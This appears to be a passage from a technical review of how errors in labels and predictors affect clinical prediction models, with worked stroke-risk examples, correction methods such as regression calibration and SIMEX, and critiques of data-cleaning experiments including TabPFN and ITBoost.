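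Choosing a different set of diagnosis codes is a smaller change. *Stroke who's counting what* tested two rules for finding strokes in hospital codes. One had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 40%, and the other had 54% and 87%. Both rules are meant to identify the same outcome and differ only in their errors, so an audit could correct either.

If a hospital has to train on cost, adding predictors can make the model worse at finding sick patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future cost, using a synthetic copy of the data from the 2019 study. One used 150 predictors, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients.

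Past spending was a good predictor of future spending, so the larger model would have looked better when tested on costs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group of patients if measuring it for everyone is too expensive. Even a group too small to train a model can show which predictors help.

Treatment can also change a label's error rates. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed cost as a measure of medical need. Across all patients, 37% of those without high need counted as high-cost, and 38% of those with high need did not. Among patients enrolled in the extra-help programme, the figures were 64% and 13%. Closer supervision leads to more spending, so a single pair of error rates would be wrong for both enrolled and unenrolled patients.

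Even a perfectly recorded stroke label can mislead if treatment prevented some of the strokes. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients would have a stroke without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the strokes. The hospital correctly records the other ten, and a model trained on these records predicts a 10% risk for similar patients. This prediction is right for patients who will get the same treatment. But if the hospital uses it to decide who needs treatment, it will underestimate their risk without treatment by two-thirds.

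Guerdan and colleagues propose a method that handles both problems. It corrects the loss with separate error rates for treated and untreated patients, then reweights each group to resemble the whole population. In their experiments, models that corrected for only one of the two problems were considerably less reliable. The method assumes that some patients of every kind went untreated, and that the predictors include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. In the example, doctors treated every high-risk patient, so the data contain no untreated ones from whom to learn the 30%.

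## When must errors in the predictors be modelled, and how?

Even with clean labels, a hospital has to work out how the recorded predictor values W differ from the true values X if the same record means something different for new patients, or if the hospital wants to know the effect of a disease or treatment.

### When recording changes after training

Suppose 30% of a clinic's patients have a risk factor that raises their risk of stroke from 4% to 24%. Staff record it in half of the patients who have it and never record it in patients who don't. Every stroke label is correct. Then the clinic adds a question to its intake form, and staff start recording the factor in 90% of the patients who have it. The table shows what happens per 1,000 patients.

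| | 50% recorded | 90% recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the factor recorded | 150 | 270 |
| Their risk of stroke | 24% | 24% |
| Patients with nothing recorded | 850 | 730 |
| Those among them who have the factor | 150 | 30 |
| Average risk with nothing recorded | 7.5% | 4.8% |

A model trained before the change predicts risks of 24% and 7.5%, both correct at the time. Afterwards it still predicts 7.5% for patients with nothing recorded, although their risk is now 4.8%. It predicts 120 strokes per 1,000 patients when there will be 100. A doctor who used the model to treat everyone above a 5% risk would treat 730 of those 1,000 patients whose risk is actually below 5%.

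Meanwhile, the AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.71 because the code now picks out more of the high-risk patients. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

Luijken and colleagues found the same pattern with continuous predictors. They simulated 432 scenarios, each with 2,000 patients to fit the model and 2,000 to test it, and repeated every scenario 10,000 times. The results for models with a single predictor were:

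| Measurement in the test data | Calibration slope | AUROC in training | AUROC in testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less precise | 0.25–0.43 | 0.75 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Unchanged | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| More precise | 2.2–3.2 | 0.66 | 0.68–0.78 |

A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. The ranges include scenarios in which the new measurement also shifted, stretched or compressed the true values. When only the random error changed, the slopes were 0.38 and 3.1.

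The earlier blood-pressure example shows where these slopes come from. Single readings had a reliability of 0.69, and the average of four readings would have a reliability of 0.90. A patient whose four-reading average is 30 mmHg above the mean has an expected usual pressure about 27 mmHg above it. For a single reading that high, the expected usual pressure is only about 21 mmHg above the mean. A model trained on averages therefore gives predictions that are too extreme when doctors enter single readings. For a numerical outcome, the calibration slope is the ratio of the two reliabilities, 0.69/0.90, or 0.77. If the model is instead trained on single readings and used with averages, the slope is 1.3.

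When Luijken and colleagues added a constant shift of a quarter of a standard deviation to every value in the test data, the AUROC stayed the same but the predicted risks were too high, by up to about 5 percentage points for patients with an even chance of the event. The same would happen if a hospital trained its model and then bought blood pressure cuffs that read too high.

The effects were smaller in models with a second predictor whose measurement did not change. A new brand of cuff would therefore probably have little effect on a model with thousands of predictors. A new electronic record system is more dangerous because it can change how staff record everything at once.

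### Testing a change before it happens

A hospital can estimate the effect of a planned change in advance. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, did this for a model that predicts the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes from age, body mass index (BMI), blood fats and fasting glucose. They first tested the model on 15,464 people from a hospital's medical examination programme. It predicted about twice as many cases as occurred, so they recalibrated its baseline risk, raising the ratio of observed to predicted cases from 0.47 to 1.02.

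The BMI values in those data came from a medical examination. In practice, patients might report their own height and weight. The researchers took a plausible range of shifts, compressions and random errors from published comparisons of reported and measured BMI. They then added such errors to the recorded BMI values and ran the model again.

The ranking hardly changed, but calibration got worse as the errors grew. In the most extreme cases, the model overestimated risks by a factor of about 1.5. An overestimate is surprising because the assumed errors mostly lower BMI, which should lower the predicted risk. But the average predicted risk was only around 1%, so Luijken and colleagues judged that the overestimate was unlikely to change treatment and that a new study to update the model would not be worthwhile.

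Their separate simulations, with a million people in each dataset, show that this result doesn't hold for every model. Changing how the only predictor was measured moved the ratio of observed to predicted events to between 0.89 and 1.19, and lowered the AUROC from 0.74 to as little as 0.58.

### Adjusting for codes that go missing

Changes in how data are recorded can be very large. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, worked with an American healthcare provider whose records showed a COVID-19 vaccination for 40.5% of 121,329 adults. According to public health data, the true figure for the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at pharmacies or stadiums, and the provider had no record of it. Adding one question to an intake form could close most of that gap almost immediately.

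They prove that, after such a change, a linear model can do worse than a model that predicts the average outcome for everyone. This can happen when the model uses one predictor to offset another. If staff stop recording the offsetting predictor, the other keeps its full weight and nothing offsets it.

Duplicate information doesn't always protect a model either. Suppose two columns hold the same fact, but the first is nearly always missing in the training data. A linear model learns to rely on the second. If the second column then goes missing and the first is filled in, the model performs no better than guessing the average. In a simulation, XGBoost (the tree-based method from the imputation experiments) did as well as if it had trained on labelled data from the new setting, because it could use whichever column was filled in. When the two predictors offset each other, it did much worse than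 if it had trained on such data. The redundancy among many imperfect predictors therefore helps only a model flexible enough to switch between them.

Zhou and colleagues also show that a hospital can sometimes correct the model before it has any new outcomes. In the intake-form example, the old data show 100 strokes per 1,000 patients and a 24% risk among patients with the factor recorded. After the change, 270 patients per 1,000 have the factor recorded. At a 24% risk, they should have about 65 of the 100 strokes, which leaves 35 among the other 730 patients, a risk of 4.8%. The hospital needs only the ratio of the two recording rates, 270 to 150, and doesn't have to know that staff used to miss half the cases.

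If the recording rate instead fell from 90% to 50%, the hospital could make its training data resemble the new records by deleting 44% of the codes at random, and then retrain.

Both calculations assume that patients' health has not changed, that staff miss codes at random and that they never enter false ones. These assumptions probably failed when Zhou and colleagues moved a model predicting death within 48 hours between two intensive-care hospitals. The model from the second hospital had an AUROC of 0.59 at the first without adjustment, and their two adjustments lowered it to 0.54 and 0.56. They point out that the hospitals probably had different kinds of patients, and that doctors may decide whether to order a test by looking at the patient.

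The adjustment would have been unnecessary if the clinic had recorded "yes", "no" or "not asked" and had chosen whom to ask at random. The risks would then be 24% for "yes", 4% for "no" and 10% for "not asked", however many patients the clinic asked.

### When the outcome influences the recording

Suppose the clinic had instead collected its training data by interviewing patients afterwards. Stroke survivors search their memories for a cause, so 90% of those who had the risk factor report it, compared with only half of the other patients who had it. Of 1,000 patients, 72 had both the factor and a stroke, and the interviewers record the factor for 65 of them. Another 228 had the factor but no stroke, and the interviewers record the factor for 114 of them.

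The model learns a risk of 36% for patients with the factor recorded and 4.3% for the rest. New patients haven't had their strokes yet, so staff will record the factor in half of those who have it, and the true risks in the two groups will be 24% and 7.5%. The AUROC will fall from 0.76 in the interview data to 0.62, even if every stroke label is correct.

Luijken and colleagues simulated a milder version, in which only the amount of random error depended on the outcome. When the training data had less random error for patients with the event than for the others, and the test data had the same amount for everyone, the calibration slope was 0.78 and the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.71. When the training data had more random error for patients with the event, the slope was 1.86 and the AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.71.

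The simplest protection is to use only what staff had recorded by the date of the prediction, but dates in hospital records can be too imprecise for this. A doctor who admits a stroke patient will test her for diabetes, and a dataset that dates diagnoses only by month could place a resulting diabetes diagnosis before the stroke.

Differential error is not always a problem for prediction. If patients with warning symptoms visit more often, as in the earlier hypertension example, and new patients do the same, a recorded diagnosis carries extra information that the model should use. Problems arise when the pattern changes, and introducing the model can itself change it. Luijken and colleagues suggest that doctors who know which predictors matter may start measuring them more carefully in patients they suspect are at risk. In their simulation of this, patients who later had the event had more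 precise measurements in the test data only, and the slope rose to 1.29.

### When recording differs between groups or sites

Suppose two clinics have the same mix of patients as before, but clinic A records the risk factor in 90% of those who have it and clinic B in 50%. If the clinics contribute equal numbers of patients, a model that doesn't include clinic as a predictor gives a risk of 6.3% for every patient with no risk factor recorded. The actual risk for these patients is 4.8% at A and 7.5% at B. The predictions are correct on average, but they understate risk at B, where the records are poorer.

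Groups of people can differ in the same way. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) used partly synthetic data to examine four risk assessment instruments that rely on records of criminal activity and that courts and other agencies in the United States use. Differences in arrest rates affected the scores of all four, and the effect fell disproportionately on Black people. Arrests often serve as labels too, and modelling errors in the predictors would not correct those labels.

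With clean labels, the obvious remedy is to include each record's source as a predictor, as Lee-St. John and colleagues recommend. The model must let the meaning of a missing code vary by clinic, and an additive score with one extra term for the clinic does this only partly. The model also needs enough patients from each source, and it can't use the identifier of a clinic that wasn't in its training data.

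When the same habits corrupt the labels, the clinic's identifier can carry the error into the predictions. Lee-St. John and colleagues therefore propose a second way to use the identifier, for sources that ought to be unrelated to the true outcome. The hospital includes the identifier when training the model, so that the model can attribute differences in recording to the source, and then sets the identifier's coefficient to zero when making predictions.

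Whether this helps depends on something that isn't in the records. In the earlier example, coders recorded a stroke for 9% of patients at clinic A and 5% at clinic B. If the patients' other records are alike, the difference has at least two possible explanations.

| | True risk at A | True risk at B | Effect of predicting 7% for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A records 90% of strokes and B records half | 10% | 10% | Removes a false difference |
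| Both clinics record every stroke | 9% | 5% | Removes a real difference |

In the first case, neutralising the clinic gives equally sick patients the same rank. In the second, it hides that patients at A need more attention, perhaps because they live in a poorer area or breathe dirtier air. The effect of setting the clinic coefficient to zero also depends on the reference category. If it is A, everyone gets A's prediction of 9%, and if it is B, everyone gets 5%.

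Neutralising the clinic can make predictions worse even when the clinics' true risks are equal. In the example with the risk factor, the average risk is 10% at both clinics, so the clinic alone does not predict stroke. But among patients with no risk factor recorded, 4% at A and 18% at B have it. A model that ignored the clinic would go back to predicting a 6.3% risk of stroke for all of these patients.

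The method proposed by Lee-St. John and colleagues could avoid this because it has two stages. The first stage learns the hidden causes from the predictors and the source identifiers, without using the outcome. It could use the clinic to infer what a missing code means, and the second stage could then leave the clinic out when predicting stroke risk from the hidden causes. Zeroing a coefficient in an ordinary one-stage model doesn't separate these two uses of the clinic. Lee-St. John and colleagues have not tested the method on data with both kinds of difference.

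### When the aim is an effect

Errors in the diabetes codes flatten the slope that best predicts stroke from those codes, so a researcher can't use it to estimate how much diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke, however much data there is.

Machine learning has made this old problem more common. Researchers now often use a language model to score texts for emotion or political slant, then use the scores as predictors in a regression. Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, simulated documents for which the true slope was −2. With a low level of error in the scores, the slope estimated by ordinary regression had a root-mean-square error of about 0.17, which was nearly the same with 5,000 documents as with 50,000. With a high level of error in the scores, the estimated slopes shrank sharply towards zero.

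Their correction needs no hand-checked scores. They split the documents at random into two halves and match each document in the first half to the most similar one in the second. This gives two scores for roughly the same content. If the errors in the two scores are independent, anything the scores have in common comes from the content. The corrected slope is

Cov(matched score, outcome) / Cov(matched score, own score)

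Error in a document's own score inflates the variance that ordinary regression divides by, but it drops out of this covariance. Statisticians call the matched score an instrumental variable. When the error was low, the method's estimate was off by 0.25 with 5,000 documents, which was worse than leaving the error uncorrected, but by 0.09 with 50,000.

Canen and Enamorado then reanalysed two published studies. One, of more than half a million speeches from the German parliament, had found that speeches with language typical of women drew fewer reactions. The correction made this effect 50% to 100% larger for most outcomes. The other had found that Chinese firms facing more political risk spent more on poverty relief, and the correction increased that effect too.

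Nobody knows the true effects in either case. The correction also requires independent errors. When Canen and Enamorado gave all the documents in a simulation a common error by disturbing the scoring model, the correction almost stopped working. At the highest level of error, it missed by 1.43, compared with 1.50 for ordinary regression. One language model scoring every speech could easily introduce such an error. The method also treats the model's average score for a given text as the true value, so if the model consistently scores irony as anger, the correction does not remove that error.

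### When the aim is a treatment choice

Choosing a treatment depends on how the benefit varies between patients, although it resembles prediction. Suppose a treatment's benefit is 1 + X, where X has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The treatment helps patients whose X is above −1 and harms the others. A randomised trial records only W, a measurement of X with a reliability of 0.5. Among patients with the same W, the average benefit is 1 + 0.5W, so the trial's results suggest treating everyone whose W is above −2.

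If doctors will also have only W, the cut-off of −2 is right. Applying the error-corrected cut-off of −1 to W would deny treatment to the 16% of patients whose readings lie between −2 and −1, who would benefit on average. But if doctors get a better test that shows X itself, using the cut-off of −2 would mean giving 14% of patients a treatment that harms them.

Spicker and Wallace (2019), in *Measurement Error and Precision Medicine*, found much the same in simulations with two treatment decisions in a row. They corrected for the error with regression calibration, which replaces each recorded value with the best estimate of the true one. They fitted the rules on 1,000 patients and applied them to 5,000 others. Corrected and uncorrected rules could perform about equally well when doctors had only error-prone values for one new patient at a time, but the corrected rules chose the best treatment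 for far more patients when doctors had the true values.

Spicker and Wallace also reanalysed data from 283 patients in STAR*D, an American trial of treatments for depression. Clinicians and patients had both rated the severity of the symptoms. With the clinicians' scores, the best choice at the first decision appeared to depend on whether the patient wanted to switch drugs or add one. With the patients' own scores, a different effect appeared at the second decision. When Spicker and Wallace treated both scores as error-prone measurements of the same thing, neither effect was statistically significant. That could be because the correction adds uncertainty, but a doctor who had relied on either score alone would have been too confident.

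### When few predictors carry the signal

No other predictor in the intake-form example reflects the risk factor. While staff record it in only half the patients who have it, 150 people with a 24% risk get the same prediction of 7.5% as 700 people with a 4% risk. A model of the recording errors could work out that 18% of patients with nothing recorded have the factor, but not which ones. Its prediction for each of them would be

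0.18 × 24% + 0.82 × 4%

which is again about 7.5%. The clinic gains nothing from modelling the error as long as recording stays the same.

Asking the 850 patients would find one more person with the factor for every five or six asked, and would raise the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.73. In this case the model of the errors is useful mainly for deciding whether the question is worth asking.

Jiang and Ma's work suggests that modelling predictor error can still help when data is scarce. It also matters more if the measurement may change later, because a model that depends on one or two predictors has no others to compensate for the change.

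### What each correction needs

The recorded values alone don't show how large their errors are. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, 25% of patients have a code for a condition. Perhaps 25% have the condition and staff record every case, or perhaps 50% have it and staff record half. Every correction therefore needs additional data or assumptions.

| Method | What it needs besides the original data |
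| --- | --- |
| Regression calibration | True values for some patients, repeated readings, or a second measurement that is right on average |
| Simulation-extrapolation | The size of the random error |
| Multiple imputation | In its simplest form, true values for some patients |
| Joint latent-variable model | True values for some patients, repeated readings, or outside knowledge of the errors |
| Recalibration | Some outcomes for patients recorded in the new way |
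| Retraining | Many such outcomes |
| Source identifier as an input | The origin of each value, and enough patients from each source |

Regression calibration replaces W with the average true value among patients with the same W and other predictors. Suppose the average blood pressure is 130 mmHg and a single reading is 160. With a reliability of 0.69, the best estimate of the patient's usual pressure is 151. To find the reliability, the hospital can take two readings from some of its patients. The variance of the difference between the two readings is twice the error variance if the errors are independent.

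Converting readings to estimated usual pressures does not improve a linear prediction model if measurement stays the same, since it only rescales the readings. It helps when the measurement changes, because the hospital can fit the outcome to the estimated usual pressures and get a slope for X instead of W. If doctors later start averaging four readings, the hospital keeps that slope but converts an average of 160 to 157, rather than to 151 as it would a single reading. To do this, it has to know how large the error is for both methods of measurement. Keogh and Bartlett (2019), in *Measurement Error as a Missing Data Problem*, note that the method is only approximate for logistic regression and requires the errors to be unrelated to the outcome once the true predictors are known.

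In simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, the analyst adds increasing amounts of random error to the predictor, records how the estimate changes, and extends the trend back to zero error. In the blood-pressure example, the fitted slope is 69% of the true one. Doubling the error variance lowers it to 53%, and tripling it lowers it to 43%. Extending the correct curve through these points gives 100%, but a quadratic curve gives only 92%, so the answer depends on the curve the analyst chooses. Spicker and Wallace note that SIMEX requires few assumptions about the data but guarantees a correct answer, given enough data, only for linear models.

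Multiple imputation treats the true values of X as missing data. If nurses measure X properly in a random sample of patients, the hospital can use that sample to estimate how X depends on W, the other predictors and the outcome. It then draws several plausible values of X for every other patient, fits the model to each completed dataset and averages the results. Because the imputation uses the outcome, the method can handle differential error. Keogh and Bartlett cite a comparison under differential error in which regression calibration gave biased estimates and multiple imputation gave approximately unbiased ones.

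However, imputation doesn't directly give a prediction for a new patient. Her outcome is still unknown, so the hospital can't use it to impute her X. The hospital needs either a true measurement of X or a separate way to estimate X from what it knows before the event.

A joint latent-variable model describes the whole process at once. It has one part for how the outcome depends on X, one for how W depends on X, and one for how X varies between patients. With Z for the predictors that have no error, and error that doesn't depend on the outcome, the probability of a patient's data is

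∫ p(Y | X, Z) · p(W | X, Z) · p(X | Z) dX

The integral averages over all the values X might have. If the hospital buys new cuffs, it can in principle replace the middle part and keep the others. But each part has to be roughly right, and the calculation can be hard.

Keogh and Bartlett used a Bayesian model to study blood pressure and deaths from cardiovascular disease in 6,519 older Americans. Only 401 of them had a second blood-pressure reading, and nearly half had no record of whether they smoked. The Bayesian model could handle the measurement error and the missing values together, as could multiple imputation. Keogh and Bartlett judged two alternatives impractical for these data with the software available: regression calibration combined with imputation, and maximum likelihood, which fits a joint model without prior assumptions about its parameters. In an earlier comparison, they had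 found that mildly informative prior assumptions can also steady the estimates when there are few repeated readings.

Recalibration and retraining need no model of the errors, but they do need outcomes recorded after the change. For a 12-month forecast, the hospital has to wait a year for them. Recalibrating only the overall level may also leave individual predictions wrong. In the intake-form example, it would correct the total number of predicted strokes by lowering the two predictions from 24% and 7.5% to about 20% and 6.2%, but the true risks are 24% and 4.8%. Adjusting the slope as well would correct both predictions, because this model has only one predictor. If a new record system changes thousands of codes by different amounts, no single slope can correct them all, and the hospital has to retrain.

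## What have experiments with both kinds of error found?

Most evidence so far concerns one kind of error at a time. Experiments that test both kinds of error on the same datasets and models would be more useful to a team dividing its budget between labels and predictors. A few studies come close to this, but the two large ones use models that are several years old, and the newer ones are small.

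### Damaging one thing at a time

*The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025) tested how six kinds of data problem affect 19 common algorithms. The first version of the study, posted in 2022, used 15 algorithms and nine datasets, split equally among three tasks: classifying cases, predicting numbers and grouping cases without using labels. The algorithms were the standard methods of the time, such as logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks.

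In that version, the researchers introduced one kind of problem at a time, in steps of 10%. In the labels, they replaced a share of the recorded classes with a randomly chosen wrong class. They did the same to every categorical predictor, and they added random noise to every value of the numerical predictors. They ran each experiment with errors in the training data only, in the test data only, and in both, using five random seeds.

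The table gives the F1 scores for classification on datasets of 1,000 bank loans, 1,473 women's choices of contraception and 7,032 telephone customers. The F1 score falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms.

| Errors in | Wrong labels | Wrong predictor values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data only | Most algorithms lost at most about 10% with 20% of labels wrong | Usually little loss at first, then a steep one |
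| Test data only | 20% wrong labels made models look up to about 10% worse | Steady decline; linear models lost about 10% when the accuracy score for predictors fell to 0.5 |
| Both | Similar to training data only, until most labels were wrong | Similar to training data only, but linear models did better |

Predictor errors did somewhat more harm than label errors when the algorithms predicted numbers. In the used-car data, random errors in the recorded prices hardly affected linear regression, but decision trees and random forests fitted the errors and did much worse.

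The numerical predictions lost the most accuracy when only the test data had predictor errors. In that case, a model trained on accurate values had to predict from noisy ones, as happens after a measurement change. *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* (2025) reports, from more than 6,000 regression models, that cleaning the training and test data differently can noticeably change a model's measured performance, sometimes for the better, and can change which model a team would choose.

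A hospital that cleans only its labels still has errors in its predictors, in both the training and the test data. In Mohammed and colleagues' experiments, performance also fell under these conditions, even though the labels were correct. In the regression experiments, the harm was greatest in the car data, which had eight predictors, followed by a set of film ratings with 12, and least in the house price data, with 79. This fits the theory that many predictors can compensate for one another's errors, but there were only three datasets, and the way the researchers added noise complicates the comparison.

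### Equal percentages are not equal doses

The study's summary rates the effects of both label errors and predictor errors as high for classification and regression, though one kind of error could still be more harmful than the other.

In a table of 1,000 cases with 20 categorical predictors, making 20% of the labels wrong produces 200 wrong entries and leaves 800 cases untouched. Making 20% of each predictor's values wrong produces 4,000 wrong entries and leaves only about 12 cases without an error.

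Noise in numerical predictors is harder still to compare. Mohammed and colleagues scaled it to the average of each column, so at the 10% level its standard deviation is 32% of that average. The car data include the year of each car. If the average year is around 2015, the noise has a standard deviation of about 640 years, which makes the column useless. If the same information were recorded as the car's age, with an average of three years, the noise would have a standard deviation of about one year and do far less damage.

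Even for yes-or-no entries, the same error rate can have very different effects. In an earlier example, half the patients had a hidden state, and each predictor was truly present in 75% of patients with the state and 25% of the others. The table shows how often a model's predictions for new patients would be correct if the outcome were the state itself and the model had unlimited training data.

| Errors | Correct predictions |
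| --- | --- |
| None, with 9 predictors | 95% |
| 20% of labels flipped at random | 95% |
| 20% of labels wrong, all of them missed cases | 91% |
| 20% of the values of each of the 9 predictors flipped | 83% |
| 20% of the values of each of 101 predictors flipped | 99.9% |

With nine predictors, the best rule is to predict the state when at least five are present, and random label errors don't change it. If all the errors are missed cases, the model predicts the state only when at least six are present. Errors in the predictors weaken each predictor's link to the state, in new patients as well as those in the training data, but 101 weak predictors are more than enough to predict it well. With few training patients, random label errors would also make predictions worse. An experimenter could therefore make either kind of error look worse by choosing the number of training patients and predictors.

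The direction of the errors matters for predictors too. If 100 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, flipping 20% of the entries at random leaves 80 true codes and adds 180 false ones, so fewer than a third of the codes are right. If a hospital instead overlooks 20% of its diabetic patients and never enters a false code, it records 80 codes, all of them correct.

### Repairing real data

Li, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *CleanML*, tried to repair data that already had problems. They used 14 datasets, seven kinds of classifier and automatic cleaning methods for five problems: missing values, outliers, duplicates, inconsistent spellings and wrong labels. For each combination, they split the data at random 20 times and tested whether cleaning made a statistically significant difference, correcting for the large number of tests.

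Only one of the datasets, Clothing, had real label errors that the researchers could study, so they added errors to four others by flipping 5% of the labels in every class, in only the largest class, or in only the smallest. This gave 13 versions in all. The cleaning software uses confident learning. Each row of the table covers 91 experiments.

| What they cleaned | Helped | No significant difference | Harmed |
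| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training labels | 19% | 59% | 22% |
| Test labels | 75% | 18% | 8% |

The paper's summary combines the two rows and concludes that cleaning wrong labels mostly helps or makes no significant difference. But cleaning the test labels changes only a model's score, not the model itself, and part of that change may be artificial. Confident learning flags labels to which a model assigns a low probability, so cleaned test labels will tend to match models' predictions more often, even where the original labels were right. The researchers also used test labels cleaned this way to judge how much cleaning the training labels helped.

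With only 5% of labels flipped, cleaning could gain little, and the software's own mistakes could easily cancel that gain. Results were worse for the real errors in Clothing. Across both rows, automatic cleaning helped in three of 14 experiments and did harm in nine. However, when people corrected the Clothing labels by hand, the resulting model beat the best one from automatic cleaning. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that the weak results had more to do with the software than with the value of correct labels.

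Repairs to the predictors helped more often. Replacing outliers helped in 31% of 560 experiments and harmed in 8%. Filling in missing values helped in 49% of 294 experiments and harmed in 24%, compared with deleting the incomplete cases. These percentages can't show that more of the budget should go to predictors than to labels, because they come from different datasets and baselines and count significant differences regardless of size. The paper gives a few sizes as illustrations. In one split of a set of brain-wave recordings, replacing outliers raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 63.4% to 66.8%.

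None of the five problems covers a wrong value that looks plausible. A rule for outliers can catch a blood pressure of 300, but not a reading of 150 that should have been 130.

### Cleaning against a robust model

The same study compared cleaning with models meant to tolerate errors. For wrong labels, cleaning did better on 11 of the 13 versions and about equally well on the other two. The robust model was an ordinary three-layer neural network, which Li and colleagues chose because deep networks are generally less sensitive to errors than older methods. For wrong labels, they did not compare cleaning with a robust loss, case selection or any other method designed for such errors.

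Cleaning could also be followed by the best of seven models, including XGBoost, while the robust approach had only the neural network. In a similar test with missing values, the robust model was a version of logistic regression built to handle them. Cleaning followed by ordinary logistic regression beat it on two of six datasets and lost on one. Cleaning followed by the best of the seven models beat it on five. So the 11 wins may reflect the choice of model more than the cleaning.

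Li and colleagues also argue, independently of these scores, that a team can use cleaned data to train any model, whereas a robust method usually handles one kind of error in one kind of model.

### Newer models for tables

Both studies began before pretrained models for tables, such as TabPFN, were in common use. TabPFN takes the labelled training table and the new cases together as input and makes its predictions in one pass, without updating its weights.

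In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) tested TabPFN on simulated data in which only two predictors were useful. In one test, they used 6,000 training cases, added 14 irrelevant predictors and flipped up to 35% of the labels at random. The AUROC didn't fall, which agrees with the earlier simulation by Zhang and colleagues.

The theory of symmetric noise predicts much the same result. By the earlier rule for how noise reduces the effective sample size, 6,000 cases with 35% of labels flipped are equivalent to about 540 clean ones, which should be plenty for learning from two predictors. The AUROC also doesn't measure how the noise distorts the predicted probabilities. With 35% of labels flipped and no correction, a case with a true risk of 5% gets a predicted risk of 36.5%.

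Hu and Ghelichi also increased the number of irrelevant predictors to 510, and the AUROC stayed high. This shows that TabPFN can ignore useless columns. They describe it as a test of feature noise, but the two useful predictors contained no errors. Random errors in those two columns would have lowered the best possible AUROC for every model.

Only one of the newer studies tests label noise and predictor noise side by side, and it does so on one dataset. *ITBoost* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new form of boosting, the method behind XGBoost. Boosting builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A mislabelled case keeps producing a large error, so it has too much influence on later trees. ITBoost records whether each case's error is positive or negative after every tree. If the sequence of signs is irregular, the method treats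 the label as less trustworthy and reduces the case's weight, to as little as 37% of what an equally large error would otherwise get.

Su and colleagues added symmetric label noise, asymmetric label noise and predictor noise to the Jasmine dataset, which has 2,984 cases and 144 predictors. They report that TabPFN did better than the established boosting methods but declined more sharply under severe asymmetric noise, while ITBoost was robust to all three kinds of noise. They plot these results as curves but don't give the numbers.

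TabPFN's decline is consistent with Hu and Ghelichi's result, because asymmetric noise can lower accuracy without changing the ranking. A better cut-off might recover much of the lost accuracy.

The evidence for ITBoost is weak, partly because its explanation doesn't fit the loss function used in its theory. With logistic loss, the error is the recorded label minus the predicted probability. This is always positive for a case labelled 1 and always negative for a case labelled 0, so the sign never changes for any case and the method has no irregularity to detect. It needs a loss that lets predictions overshoot the label, such as squared error.

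The results without added noise are also surprising. On the Bioresponse dataset, ITBoost was 91.7% accurate, compared with 80.6% for TabPFN and between 75.8% and 79.8% for six boosting methods. Tolerance of label noise could explain such a lead only if the original labels contained many errors. A flaw in the evaluation could also explain it, and someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

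Su and colleagues also compared two variants of ITBoost with symmetric noise of up to 50%. With two classes, flipping half the labels would leave no information for any method to learn from, whereas replacing half with random draws would make only about a quarter of the labels wrong, since about half the draws would be right by chance. Studies of label noise use both definitions, so 50% noise in one study may correspond to 25% in another.

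Results for TabPFN may not apply to its successors either. In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model of this type on about 35 million simulated datasets. Without tuning, it beat a tuned version of TabPFN's successor on two large benchmarks. It did substantially worse when they trained it on an earlier model's simulated data. The simulated training data could also affect how well a model handles errors, so each new model needs its own noise tests.

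### Why random errors flatter the models

Except in Clothing, all the label errors in these studies were randomly generated. Robust training and software that looks for wrong labels both rely on the cases around a wrong label being labelled correctly. This is usually true of random errors, so both methods look better in these tests than they would on a hospital's records.

Su and colleagues say openly that their method doesn't cover systematic errors, which produce the same steady pattern as difficult cases with correct labels.

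Random errors in the predictors are also easier to handle, because a model can average out errors that are independent from column to column. Mohammed and colleagues added errors of this kind, *From Garbage to Gold* simulated them, and in the main imputation experiments values went missing independently of one another. None of these experiments included a coding habit that causes errors in predictors and labels together.

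The two clinics from an earlier example show how much this can hide. Clinic A misses 10% of diabetes cases and 10% of strokes, and clinic B misses half of each. If the clinics are the same size, they miss 30% of each on average. An experimenter who knew only the averages might delete 30% of the diabetes codes and 30% of the strokes at random from clean records. A model trained on those records would predict a stroke risk of 21% for patients with a diabetes code and 4.7% for those without. After an audit of the strokes, the predictions would be 30% and 6.7%. The audit wouldn't change how the model ranks patients, so the experimenter would conclude that an audit helps only with calibration.

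With the real pattern of errors, the audit also corrected the ranking of the two clinics' patients. The two versions have the same average error rates, but only one contains the shared error.

The original data in such experiments may already contain errors, and the errors that the experimenter adds come on top of these. Mohammed and colleagues treat their original datasets as correct. For the bank loans, they used a corrected version because another researcher had found inconsistencies in the table that explained the codes.

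### The missing comparison

To find out whether cleaning only the labels is a good use of money, researchers would need records in which one real source of error has damaged both labels and predictors, along with an independent source for the true values. They could then train the same model on the data as recorded, with the labels corrected, with the predictors corrected, and with both corrected. Comparing the results would show how much harm each kind of error does and whether correcting one makes it more or less useful to correct the other. Mohammed and colleagues could not test whether the two corrections affect each other, because they never damaged labels and predictors together.

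If every entry costs the same to check, the money for checking 20,000 labels pays for checking 20 predictors in only 1,000 patients. The hospital has to audit labels only for the patients it trains the model on, but correct predictors help a new patient only if staff also record her values correctly. A fair comparison of budgets would therefore have to include the cost of better records for as long as the hospital uses the model.

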